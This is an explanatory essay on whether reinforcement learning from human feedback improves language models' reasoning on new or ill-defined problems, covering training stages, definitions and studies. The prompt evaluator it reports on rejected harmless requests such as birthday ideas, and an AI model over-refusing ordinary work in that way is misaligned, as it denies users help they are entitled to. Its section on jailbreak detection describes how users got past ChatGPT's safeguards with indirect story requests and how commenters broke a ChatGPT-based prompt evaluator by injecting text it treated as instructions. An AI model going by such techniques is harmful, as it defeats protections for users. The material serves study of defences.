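# Does Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Improve Reasoning on New or Ill-Defined Problems?

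## How human feedback turns a base model into a tuned one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Developers adopted the method to make chatbots follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. Some researchers hold that models tuned with human feedback also reason better than untuned ones on unfamiliar or poorly specified problems, such as deciding whether a prompt is an attempt to trick a chatbot. Testing that idea requires separating the effect of human feedback from the effects of the large amount of other training a modern chatbot goes through.

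### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set out:

$$\Pr(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting these parameters so that the model gives high probability to the texts in a very large collection.

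The same formula lets a researcher calculate an answer's probability directly from a model, without generating text. Suppose a model is given a yes-or-no question and assigns a probability of 0.60 to "yes" as the next token, 0.20 to "no", and the rest to other tokens. Counting only the two answers, the probability of "yes" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 75%. For a longer answer, the researcher multiplies the token probabilities together, which puts long answers at a disadvantage because each extra token can only shrink the product.

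A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because the model learned the statistics of language while the user wants something done. Developers cannot simply train the model on what the user wants, because many goals cannot be written as a formula; Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a request for something funny.

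Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. Developers train the model further on example answers, which it learns to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of this stage and the later ones. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a tuned version of the base model GPT-3 whose answers people preferred to GPT-3's own. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, to label its data. For the first stage, they wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others sent to OpenAI's models by customers. A model trained this way on good summaries learns to produce similar ones without anyone specifying what makes a summary good.

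Post-training is all training after pretraining, and a tuned model is a base model that has had any of it. A model can therefore be tuned without RLHF.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In the next stage, the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine of the models' answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs of answers per prompt. Most of the answers came from models that had been through SFT only.

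Those pairs train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In InstructGPT it was a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest model it went on to score (175 billion). Its training rests on an assumption from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, about how scores relate to choices: the larger the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely a person is to pick the higher one. For one pair, the loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small, is

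$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is now the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score, and $\phi$ the reward model's own parameters. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs from a prompt, and then over prompts.

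If the two answers score the same, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the scores toward the labeller's ranking. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every answer's score would not change it. A score of 3 therefore means that people would probably choose the answer over one to the same prompt that scores 1, not that the answer is correct or even good.

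Any two of the contractors picked the same answer about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not to human values in general. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a further problem that directly affects unfamiliar tasks. The comparisons cover a tiny part of what a user might ask, and a reward model can assign wrong scores to prompts and answers unlike those it was fitted on.

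### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last stage the SFT model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the SFT model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. The quantity to be maximised, in the usual notation, is

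$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of answers $y$ that the current model $\pi_\theta$ writes to prompts $x$ from the training set. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which in InstructGPT was the SFT model, not the base model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each answer the current model writes, we divide its probability under the current model by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over answers and prompts, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers.

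The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Say training has raised one answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.20. The logarithm of that tenfold ratio is 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer has to earn 0.23 extra points of reward to pay for the change. Without a penalty, the model can wander off to odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. (The objective also has an exact solution, in which each of the starting model's answers becomes more or less probable according to its reward.)

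The roughly 31,000 prompts in this stage of InstructGPT's training carried no human labels, so human judgement reached the model only through the reward model's scores. The reward model scored finished answers, and no person or program graded the steps leading to them.

OpenAI's final training method also mixed some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, because tuning had lowered the models' scores on some standard language tests. The InstructGPT models that most people cite were therefore trained with SFT, RLHF and additional text prediction.

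### Other sources of the training signal

Several other methods do a similar job, and the clearest way to tell them apart is to ask where the training signal comes from.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same human comparisons as RLHF but, as Chaudhari and colleagues explain, reformulates the objective so that reinforcement learning isn't needed. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers generated during training.

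With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a version it calls Constitutional AI. The model first criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Then, during reinforcement learning, an AI judge uses the same principles to choose the more harmless answer. People write the principles but do not judge individual answers in that phase.

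Rubric-based rewards are more detailed. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as "mentions the main side effect" or "asks for the missing date", and a grading model checks the answer against each one. The reward is the share of criteria the answer meets, often with some criteria weighted more heavily than others. The signal comes from whoever wrote the list and from the grading model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores responses with a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert contrasts two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which can be more or less clear, complete and helpful, so scoring it requires a model of what people prefer. The other asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and a few lines of code can check whether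 the response ends in 77 and return 1 or 0. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. Many different programs can pass the same tests, so a task can be verifiable without having a single right answer. It must still have a test of success that somebody could write down beforehand, which many ill-defined problems lack.

RLVR is the method most closely tied to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The steps help because each token depends on all the text before it, so the model can build on partial results it has already written. In Lambert's example, DeepSeek V3 responds to a request for a short poem about a goldfish by writing one immediately, while DeepSeek R1, which was trained with large-scale RLVR, first writes several paragraphs of notes on imagery, theme and rhyme. On harder problems the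 notes can run to thousands of tokens. RLVR training samples several answers to each question, shifts the model towards the correct ones, and repeats the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times.

A chain of thought also makes a model's answer probabilities harder to interpret. The probability of "yes" may be 0.95 after one chain and 0.10 after another, and neither is the model's overall probability of answering yes. Researchers estimate the overall probability by sampling many chains and counting how often the final answer is yes.

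### Two meanings of "RLHF"

Strictly, RLHF is the procedure above, in which people judge answers, a reward model learns from the judgements, and reinforcement learning raises the reward. The term is also used loosely for everything that happens to a model after pretraining, even by specialists. In Lambert's chapter, the caption to a list of notable reasoning models from 2025 describes that year as the first of substantial inference-time scaling "with RLHF". Yet most of the models are listed for other kinds of reinforcement learning, and one, K2-V2, had only SFT after pretraining.

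The habit has already produced one well-known mistake. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 models. The base model spread its probability over many possible answers, while the tuned one often put nearly all of it on a few. The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF". Several credible sources then told the author that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on examples that included model answers given top marks by human raters. The ratings helped select the training examples but did not serve as a reward during training. The author changed the title, asked readers to substitute "mystery method" for RLHF throughout, and admitted to not remembering exactly how the assumption had arisen.

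The observations still held after the correction, but the explanation that RLHF caused the narrowing did not, and RLHF may even have the opposite effect. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the narrowing was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models that had been through RLHF, some of which gave more varied output than their base models. The post described its experiments as early, so the reversal is tentative. Still, a finding about SFT had circulated as a finding about RLHF, and the same misattribution can occur in claims that RLHF improves reasoning.

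### Post-training in 2026

Leading laboratories describe their training only in outline, but they disclose enough to show that human comparisons are now one ingredient among many. Lambert gives part of the reason in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the textbook. When RLHF began, only people could write answers good enough to train on or judge them reliably. As models improved, that stopped being true, and model-written data is far cheaper.

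OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Its short section on training does not mention human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document about how the model should behave. It also says that paid workers still contribute "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the training summary for the next version did not meaningfully differ.

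*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. In 2025, the great majority of the data Anthropic used to try to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was standard RLHF data from chats. The company now lists three components: further training on model-written documents that reflect the constitution, including stories about AIs that behave well; SFT on careful answers to difficult questions; and reinforcement learning in a varied set of environments. Lambert describes a similar general pattern, writing that reasoning models still use a great deal of RLHF, but alongside far more RLVR than before, and that the order varies.

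This also makes it harder to define the untuned model in a comparison. The documents that Kutasov and colleagues describe resemble pretraining text, and their experiments train the model on them before it has learned to chat. Anthropic's card also lists text generated by other models among the training data. A base model from 2026 may therefore have some of the habits of tuned models before its own tuning begins.

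OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions for them to resist. If GPT-6 Astra recognises a trick prompt that its base model would miss, the reason could be this training, with human preferences contributing little or nothing.

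## The claim, and what "new" and "ill-defined" mean in it

Trick prompts became a public problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Users got past its safety measures on the first day with these prompts, called jailbreaks, mostly by asking indirectly. For example, a chatbot that refused to explain a crime might still write a story in which a character explained it. A week later, Stuart_Armstrong and rgorman (2022) proposed in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* that a second language model should read each prompt first and decide whether the chatbot should see it.

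### ChatGPT as a prompt evaluator

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, the founders of Aligned AI, used ChatGPT itself as this prompt evaluator. They told it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for suspicion, and warned it that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. Then they pasted in the prompt under test and asked for a yes or no, followed by a step-by-step explanation. If ChatGPT answered no, the user would get an error message.

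Their post lists nine verdicts. The evaluator rejected seven prompts, including a request for a poem about burglary, a drug recipe wrapped in a story about an oracle, and some role-plays meant to draw out an AI's plan against humanity. It allowed a question about the time in a city, and one of the role-plays after the two had removed every hint of bad intent from it.

Armstrong and Gorman put a 95% probability on somebody breaking their exact approach within a week, and commenters soon did. Many of the successful attacks worked because the evaluator received its instructions and the suspect prompt as a single block of text, so an attacker could write something that the model treated as part of its instructions.

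Commenters also found that the evaluator rejected harmless requests. One commenter sent four in separate sessions, and the evaluator rejected them all. It allowed a request for birthday ideas for a ten-year-old only after commenters reworded the request to stress safety. A lower threshold for rejection would produce both the correct rejections and the false ones. Another commenter changed the evaluator's instructions by replacing Yudkowsky with an unnamed AI researcher and dropping the request for an explanation. The evaluator still rejected every malicious example this commenter tried, but it allowed the harmless ones. The model was the same throughout, so the wording of the instructions made the difference.

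The order of the output matters more here. Robert Miles, a commenter, asked why the model had to give its answer before its reasoning. Armstrong agreed that the other order was better, and a note in the post says that ChatGPT has already decided with its first syllable and the explanation only follows. Since a model writes its tokens in order, reasons that come after the verdict cannot have influenced the verdict. Even the explanations that looked impressive are therefore not evidence that the model reasoned its way to the answer, although it may have done some relevant computation before the first word.

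One of the commenters who had broken the evaluator published a revised version early in 2023. It dropped Yudkowsky's name, marked the start and end of the suspect prompt with a random string of letters, and asked for a safety rating from 0 to 5. The birthday request, which the original had rejected, now scored 5. A disguised request for help with tax fraud scored 0. So did two attacks that had fooled the original, after they were reworded to fit the new format. The revision looks like an improvement, but the commenter published only a few of the examples tried and no error rates. The evaluator still gave its rating before its explanation.

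More systematic tests of prompt evaluators followed in 2025. The two early tests can't show that human feedback helps, because neither compares a base model with a tuned one. Armstrong and Gorman didn't claim that it helps. They expected the evaluator to catch more attacks as language models became more capable in general.

### A conjecture without a founding paper

No single paper is the standard source for the idea that RLHF improves reasoning on such tasks. The nearest early statement is in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), which gave people and models simple sorting tasks with a partly hidden rule. Large models trained on human feedback data approached or exceeded human accuracy, and neither size nor feedback data was enough alone. The conclusion covers only one part of reasoning, working out which task someone intends. "Human feedback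 data" is also a broader term than RLHF. One of the two best models, text-davinci-002, was not a product of RLHF, though the Conjecture post had described it as one.

Ouyang and colleagues reported something similar about InstructGPT. It could summarise code, answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in its tuning data. They saw this as a promising sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions, but noted that GPT-3 could also do these tasks with more careful prompting. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) goes a little further and calls RLHF promising for improving the "model capacity" of models that have been through SFT, though that term could cover almost any improvement.

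None of these statements amounts to the stronger claim, though a reader could easily combine them into it. The stronger claim is a conjecture, and testing it requires defining its terms.

### What makes a problem ill-defined

The term "ill-defined" comes from research on human and machine problem solving in the 1960s. Walter Reitman, who gave the first extensive account of such problems, studied a composer writing a fugue. The composer starts with one main constraint, that the result must be a fugue, and generates the others along the way. Even the first is an "open constraint", meaning it is incompletely specified. Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, called a problem ill structured when only weak methods are available for it. These are general techniques, such as trial and error, that use little knowledge of the particular problem.

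Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, started from the other side and listed what a well-structured problem has:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. Some representation, which Simon calls a problem space, covers the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
3. The representation covers the legal moves, and also any other moves the solver might consider.
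4. It has room for any knowledge about the problem that the solver can acquire.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the world, the representation predicts the effects of those actions with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

A problem is well structured to the extent that it has these features. Designing a house has none of them at the start. There is no mechanical test for a good house, and nobody could list in advance every shape and material an architect might think of. Simon held that the boundary is vague and depends on the solver. Chess has a best move in principle, but no player or program of his time could compute it, so both relied on rough estimates. Choosing a single move can be well structured even though playing a whole game is not.

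A shorter definition is enough for testing language models. A problem is ill-defined if its goal, permitted steps or test of success is not fully given. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) focus mainly on the test of success. They define an ill-defined task as one that has no fixed objective standard for success and requires interpretation, judgement or a guess at an unstated preference.

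Simon's account also suggests that much of the skill in reasoning about an ill-defined problem lies in supplying the missing structure. His architect recalls requirements as the work proceeds (the lot, the number of storeys, the heating) and so turns a vague job into a series of smaller, well-structured ones. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the written reasoning of 18 language models with recordings of people thinking aloud, and found that the models often skip this step. They most often began building a solution before they had set out the problem, whereas successful reasoning, in both models and people, first identified the relevant features and constraints.

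### Ambiguous, underspecified, unanswerable and hard to check

Writers on language models often conflate ill-definedness with several other difficulties. *TIPS* (2026), for example, uses "ill-posed" for any problem that has no valid answer or more than one plausible answer. The causes it lists include unclear references, missing dates or places, unclear intentions and conflicting conditions. These causes call for different responses, so a test that mixes them can hide which ones a model handles well.

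| Kind of problem | What causes the difficulty | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-defined | The goal, permitted steps or test of success is partly open | Design a house for a family of five | Adopts sensible constraints and meets them |
| Ambiguous | The wording has more than one reading | The nurse handed the doctor her phone. Whose phone was it? | Sets out the readings or asks |
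| Underspecified | Information that would settle the answer is missing | Who is the president? (no country or date) | Asks, or states an assumption |
| Unanswerable | No valid answer exists | Find the area of a triangle with sides 2, 3 and 9 | Explains why there is no answer |
| Hard to check | An answer exists, but testing one costs too much | What is the best first move in chess? | Gives an estimate and says how uncertain it is |

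The kinds overlap. The question about the phone is ambiguous, and it is also underspecified, because one more sentence of the story would settle it. Tamkin and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity in the task from ambiguity in the input. In the phone example, the task is clear (say whose phone it is) but the input is ambiguous. In their experiments, the sentences were clear, but a model couldn't tell whether to sort them by, say, the animal or the location they mentioned. Skill at handling one kind of ambiguity may not carry over to the other.

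Four cases show how the definitions work in practice.

A competition mathematics problem counts as well-defined here, however difficult it is, because it has a stated goal and an answer that a program can check. *Complex Cognition* (2026) classes textbook mathematics as basically well structured, because the conditions are about sufficient and the goal is clear, and adds that well-structured problems can still be hard. Simon would have had a reservation, because he required one fixed space to hold all the useful knowledge, and a solver may move the problem into a different representation, for instance by turning algebra into geometry. But applying that requirement so strictly would make nearly every interesting problem ill-defined, and the term would no longer distinguish one problem from another.

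Writing an essay on the causes of the First World War is ill-defined in all three respects, because the goal is vague, any method is allowed, and competent markers disagree about the result. The question can still be unambiguous, and it can certainly be answered.

A sum with a number missing, such as 7 + 5 + a blank, is underspecified but not ill-defined, because everyone knows what a sum is and how to check one. The correct answer is 12 plus the missing number, and a program could mark it. The hard part is noticing the gap and not filling it with a guess. A small part of the problem is still ill-defined, because it is unclear whether the solver may ask for the number or assume one.

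Jailbreak detection has no settled test of success, even though the answer is yes or no. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that "harmful" content has no formal definition, so judging whether an attack succeeded is partly subjective. It also isn't always obvious what should count as an attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence gets harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

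The discussion under Armstrong and Gorman's post contains disputes of this sort. The evaluator had rejected a prompt that asked the chatbot to imitate a computer terminal. Armstrong and Gorman found its explanation surprisingly good, but a commenter argued that it should have accepted the prompt, since an imaginary terminal harms nobody. When another commenter presented a prompt that the evaluator had accepted, Gorman replied that the evaluator had been right, because ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous when it received the prompt. Gorman was judging the prompt by what one particular chatbot did with it, whereas the evaluator had been instructed to judge whether the prompt would be safe to show to a superintelligent AI. One commenter remarked that the real Yudkowsky would not send such an AI any messages at all. By that standard, even the rejections of harmless requests were correct.

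### How a scoring key changes the problem

To compare two models on an ill-defined problem, somebody has to score their answers, but a scoring key gives the problem a definite test of success, which is the first item on Simon's list. A researcher who labels 500 prompts "attack" or "harmless" has made jailbreak detection partly well-defined, and the experiment measures agreement with those labels. Simon thought that problems in general start out ill-structured and become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

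Testing can still be useful, because a model that never sees the key faces an open problem and has to work out what a sensible person would count as an attack. But a model trained on many examples scored in the same way may have learned the key, so the same questions can be ill-defined for a base model and nearly well-defined for its tuned version.

Keys can also miss most of what matters. IFEval, a popular test of instruction following, checks mechanical features such as length and required keywords. Zhou and Shbita scored a dummy program on it that answers every instruction with the same meaningless string of letters. The program got 17.55, not far below the 19.72 of GPT-2, an old language model. They also asked models to turn descriptions into diagrams, which they scored on several criteria. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the logic score of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from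 67.71 to 80.58, but its combined score fell. Whether the model had improved depended on how the key weighted the criteria.

Even responses to moral dilemmas can be scored. When Li and colleagues told the strongest models to isolate the competing positions, then list possible resolutions, then trace the consequences of each, accuracy on dilemmas rose by 18.8 percentage points. That is a large gain, but "accuracy" here depends on someone's decision about what counts as a good response.

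Jailbreak research often uses another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail on the prompts the judge gets wrong. A fair comparison between a base and a tuned model would need an answer key that several people independently support and that neither model has trained on.

### New to whom, and at what level

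A problem can be a new instance of a familiar task, a new task, or part of a new domain. Suppose a model has trained on thousands of prompts labelled as jailbreaks or harmless. An unseen prompt that uses a familiar trick is a new instance. Judging which of two attacks would do more damage is a new task, because it requires a different kind of judgement. Vetting commands to laboratory equipment would be a new domain, with new dangers and new signs of bad intent. Trained models routinely succeed on new instances, so the claim about RLHF is interesting mainly for new tasks and domains.

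Published results don't always reach that level. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed none to the training data. That guards against memorised answers, but many of the requests were presumably of familiar kinds. Zhou and Shbita note that the tuning data for Tulu 3, an openly documented model, included a set with the same structure as IFEval. A high IFEval score may then reflect practice with that format, and the model could still do badly on unfamiliar kinds of constraint.

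A problem may also be new relative to the tuning data but not to pretraining. Summaries of code were rare in InstructGPT's tuning data, but GPT-3 could already write them when prompted carefully, so the skill must have come from pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, not RLHF, applies a stricter standard by looking at how much of a task pretraining covered. That standard is the right one for a claim about new reasoning, but outsiders can seldom apply it. Developers rarely publish their training data, and as Rando and colleagues observe, these data cover virtually the entire internet, with no clear boundary between what a model has seen and what it hasn't.

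Jailbreak detection shows how a task can stop being new. In December 2022, people had just begun to attack ChatGPT, although the web already had plenty of writing about confidence tricks and computer hacking. By 2026, the web had years of discussion of jailbreaks, and OpenAI was training its models against an automated attacker. Detecting jailbreaks is no longer a new task for a leading model, though a particular attack may be a new instance of it.

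A problem can be new but well-defined, like a freshly written competition problem, or ill-defined but familiar, like a school essay. The claim that RLHF helps on "new or ill-defined" problems is therefore two claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the other.

### The argument in four premises

With these definitions, the case for the claim runs as follows:

1. Tuned models do better than their base models on certain tasks.
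2. Those tasks are new or ill-defined.
3. RLHF caused the difference, and other parts of the training did not.
4. The difference lies in reasoning.

Therefore RLHF improves reasoning on new or ill-defined problems.

The argument needs all four premises. Suppose a tuned evaluator catches 90 of 100 jailbreaks and its base model catches 60. Premise 1 may still be false, because the tuned model might also reject far more harmless prompts. Premise 2 is false if all the attacks are rewordings of published ones and the researchers' labels follow a simple rule. Premise 3 is false if a version trained with SFT alone also catches 90, because RLHF then added nothing.

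Premise 4 is the hardest to establish. "Reasoning" means reaching a conclusion from the available information through intermediate steps on which the conclusion depends. The base model might be able to take all those steps and still score badly because it continues the text with another question instead of giving a verdict. Tuning would then have made an existing ability easier to use. The tuned model might also score better because it has a lower threshold for suspicion or, if people grade its explanations, because it writes more persuasive ones.

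Testing the premises also requires different experiments. Running both models on the same questions tests premise 1. Testing premise 3 requires versions of one model saved between training stages, which few developers release, and testing premise 4 requires a way to tell whether the intermediate steps affected the answer.

### Why RLHF might help

The first reason to expect human feedback to help with open problems in particular is that it gives a model practice at inferring intent. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to try to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to consider unstated wishes such as a wish for true answers. Many of the prompts were open-ended. About 46% of those in the reward model's data asked for a piece of writing, and another 11% asked for brainstorming. One illustrative prompt asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career and leaves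 almost everything else open. A model that learns to answer such requests well might learn to fill in missing goals more generally.

But the contractors were also told to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, so the training left out some of the most ill-defined cases. Classification, the category closest to jailbreak detection, made up only 3.5% of the prompts. Detecting jailbreaks also requires suspecting users, which is somewhat different from giving them what they want.

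Practice with ambiguous tasks may not require reinforcement learning, either. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the tuned models had been trained on ambiguous instructions together with examples that resolved them. When they fine-tuned a base model on 272 examples of ambiguous tasks, it matched text-davinci-002 on kinds of task it had not been trained on. The same training without the ambiguity brought no improvement. The ambiguity of the examples seems to have mattered more than the training method.

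A second reason is that RLHF provides a training signal where no answer key exists, which was its original purpose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems for goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify", including tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot demonstrate. They worked with simulated robots and video games, not language models. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward formula. RLHF needs only a person who can tell better from worse, whereas RLVR needs a check that a program can run and SFT needs somebody who can write a good answer.

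The result then depends on whether people can recognise a good answer. They can easily recognise a backflip in two seconds, but harm in a prompt or an answer may be harder to spot. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Simon's point about preparation implies a deeper limit, because the reward model is itself a scoring key. RLHF replaces the open problem "write a good answer" with the definite problem "write an answer that scores highly", and the language model gets better at scoring highly. How much its answers improve depends on how closely the scores match what people would conclude after careful thought, on prompts unlike those in the comparisons.

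The third reason is that RLHF trains the model on its own answers, including its mistakes. The example answers in SFT usually come from somebody else and don't point out the model's habitual errors. *A Survey of Large Language Models* describes RLHF as learning by contrast between the model's good and bad responses. For example, a model that tends to treat the missing number in a sum as zero might never meet an SFT example that corrects this. Under RLHF, it would produce the error during training, and a reward model that detected the error would give it a low score.

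The correction works only if the people who compared the answers noticed such errors and disliked them. If they preferred a confident total to a request for the missing number, the same procedure would strengthen the habit. A model can also learn from its own mistakes without human feedback. RLVR and reinforcement learning from AI feedback both score answers that the model wrote itself, so a model that no human had judged could show the same benefit.

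## Do tuned models do better on ambiguous and unfamiliar tasks?

If practice at inferring intent helps with open problems, tuned models should beat their base models on tasks that are not fully specified. Tamkin and colleagues ran the closest test of this, and their results are more uneven than the headline finding about large models suggests.

### Finding a hidden rule

Their test, AmbiBench, has six tasks. In each, a person or a model reads short sentences and labels them X or Y according to one feature: whether the subject is a human or an animal, whether the place is indoors or outdoors, whether a leader is religious, whether the pronoun is "he" or "she", whether there is a proper noun, or whether there is a negation. The features come in pairs, and every sentence varies in both features of its pair, so a label can have two explanations. For example:

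| Sentence | Subject | Place | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon | animal | outdoors | X |
| The director is in the museum | human | indoors | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | human | outdoors | ? |

After two labeled sentences, X could mean "animal" or "outdoors". The sentence about the hiker would be labeled Y under the animal rule and X under the outdoors rule. The correct label is X because the researchers chose location as the rule, but a solver can't know that from the first two labels.

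In one experiment, the prompt contained two labelled sentences and an instruction that either stated the labelling rule or withheld it. With the rule stated, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks, and the tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. The other models, including the smaller tuned ones and two base models with more than 170 billion parameters, did much worse. Stating the rule removes the ambiguity, though, so this experiment mostly measured whether a model could use an instruction.

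The other experiment tests the claim more directly. The instructions did not state the rule, and the solver labelled 20 sentences, learning the right label after each. The first label leaves two possible rules, and each later sentence has an even chance of showing which is right. After five labels, only one sequence in 16 is still ambiguous, so an ideal reasoner would make almost no mistakes after that. Every model fell well short of that standard, as did the 96 people who took part. But text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the people, whose accuracy was similar to that of two base models, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and OpenAI's curie.

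The effect of tuning depended on model size. At curie's size (6.7 billion parameters), the tuned version did worse than the base model, while at davinci's size (175 billion), it did far better. Size alone didn't help, since the curie base model beat the much larger davinci base model. Each model was tested on 720 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. However, the comparisons may not isolate the effect of tuning. OpenAI had not published the tuned models' sizes, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that a tuned model and its supposed base may differ in size and training data.

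Even models that labelled well couldn't always state the rule. When Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models to name the withheld category after 20 examples, the models sometimes succeeded for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four categories.

A more realistic trial tested only text-davinci-002. The prompt gave two example commands that created online storage in a Japanese data centre for people with Japanese names, then asked for storage for someone else. It did not make clear whether the location should depend on the name. The model switched to another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same national origin nearly eliminated the problem. So a model that did very well on AmbiBench still guessed at an unstated rule in a setting where few users would notice.

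### The early record

Ouyang and colleagues found a large benefit on open-ended requests. Their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, falling to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The preference figures are harder to interpret as a measure of reasoning, because InstructGPT was trained to satisfy the same kind of preference. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that the benefit carried over to code and other languages, but they tried out examples rather than running a scored test.

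Training a model to behave as people want can make it lose some ability, which is called an alignment tax. The usual example is InstructGPT, whose scores dropped on some standard language tests, though adding pretraining text to its training reversed much of the drop.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the alignment tax depends on model size. They trained a range of Anthropic models with RLHF in the strict sense and tested them on general knowledge, reading and common sense. Small models got worse. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, a gain Bai and colleagues called an alignment bonus. They did about as well as before when the prompt included examples, so the bonus may reflect a better grasp of what the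 question asked for.

Tuning barely changed the exam scores of the much larger GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the tuned one on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. Those questions are well-defined, and many are of a familiar kind, so the result doesn't show whether tuning helps on ambiguous or unfamiliar tasks.

Some early results on less clearly defined tasks favoured tuning. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) tested whether models could work out an implied answer. For example, if someone asks "Are you coming tonight?" and hears "I have an exam tomorrow", the reply implies no. Models tuned on a wide variety of instructions did significantly better than base models, and the best base model would have needed at least five times as many parameters to catch up. Models tuned on conversations, or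 on instructions written once for a whole dataset, still did significantly worse than humans. The paper attributes the improvement to the variety of training tasks, which isn't specific to human feedback. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) cites later work in which training on preferences also improved this kind of understanding.

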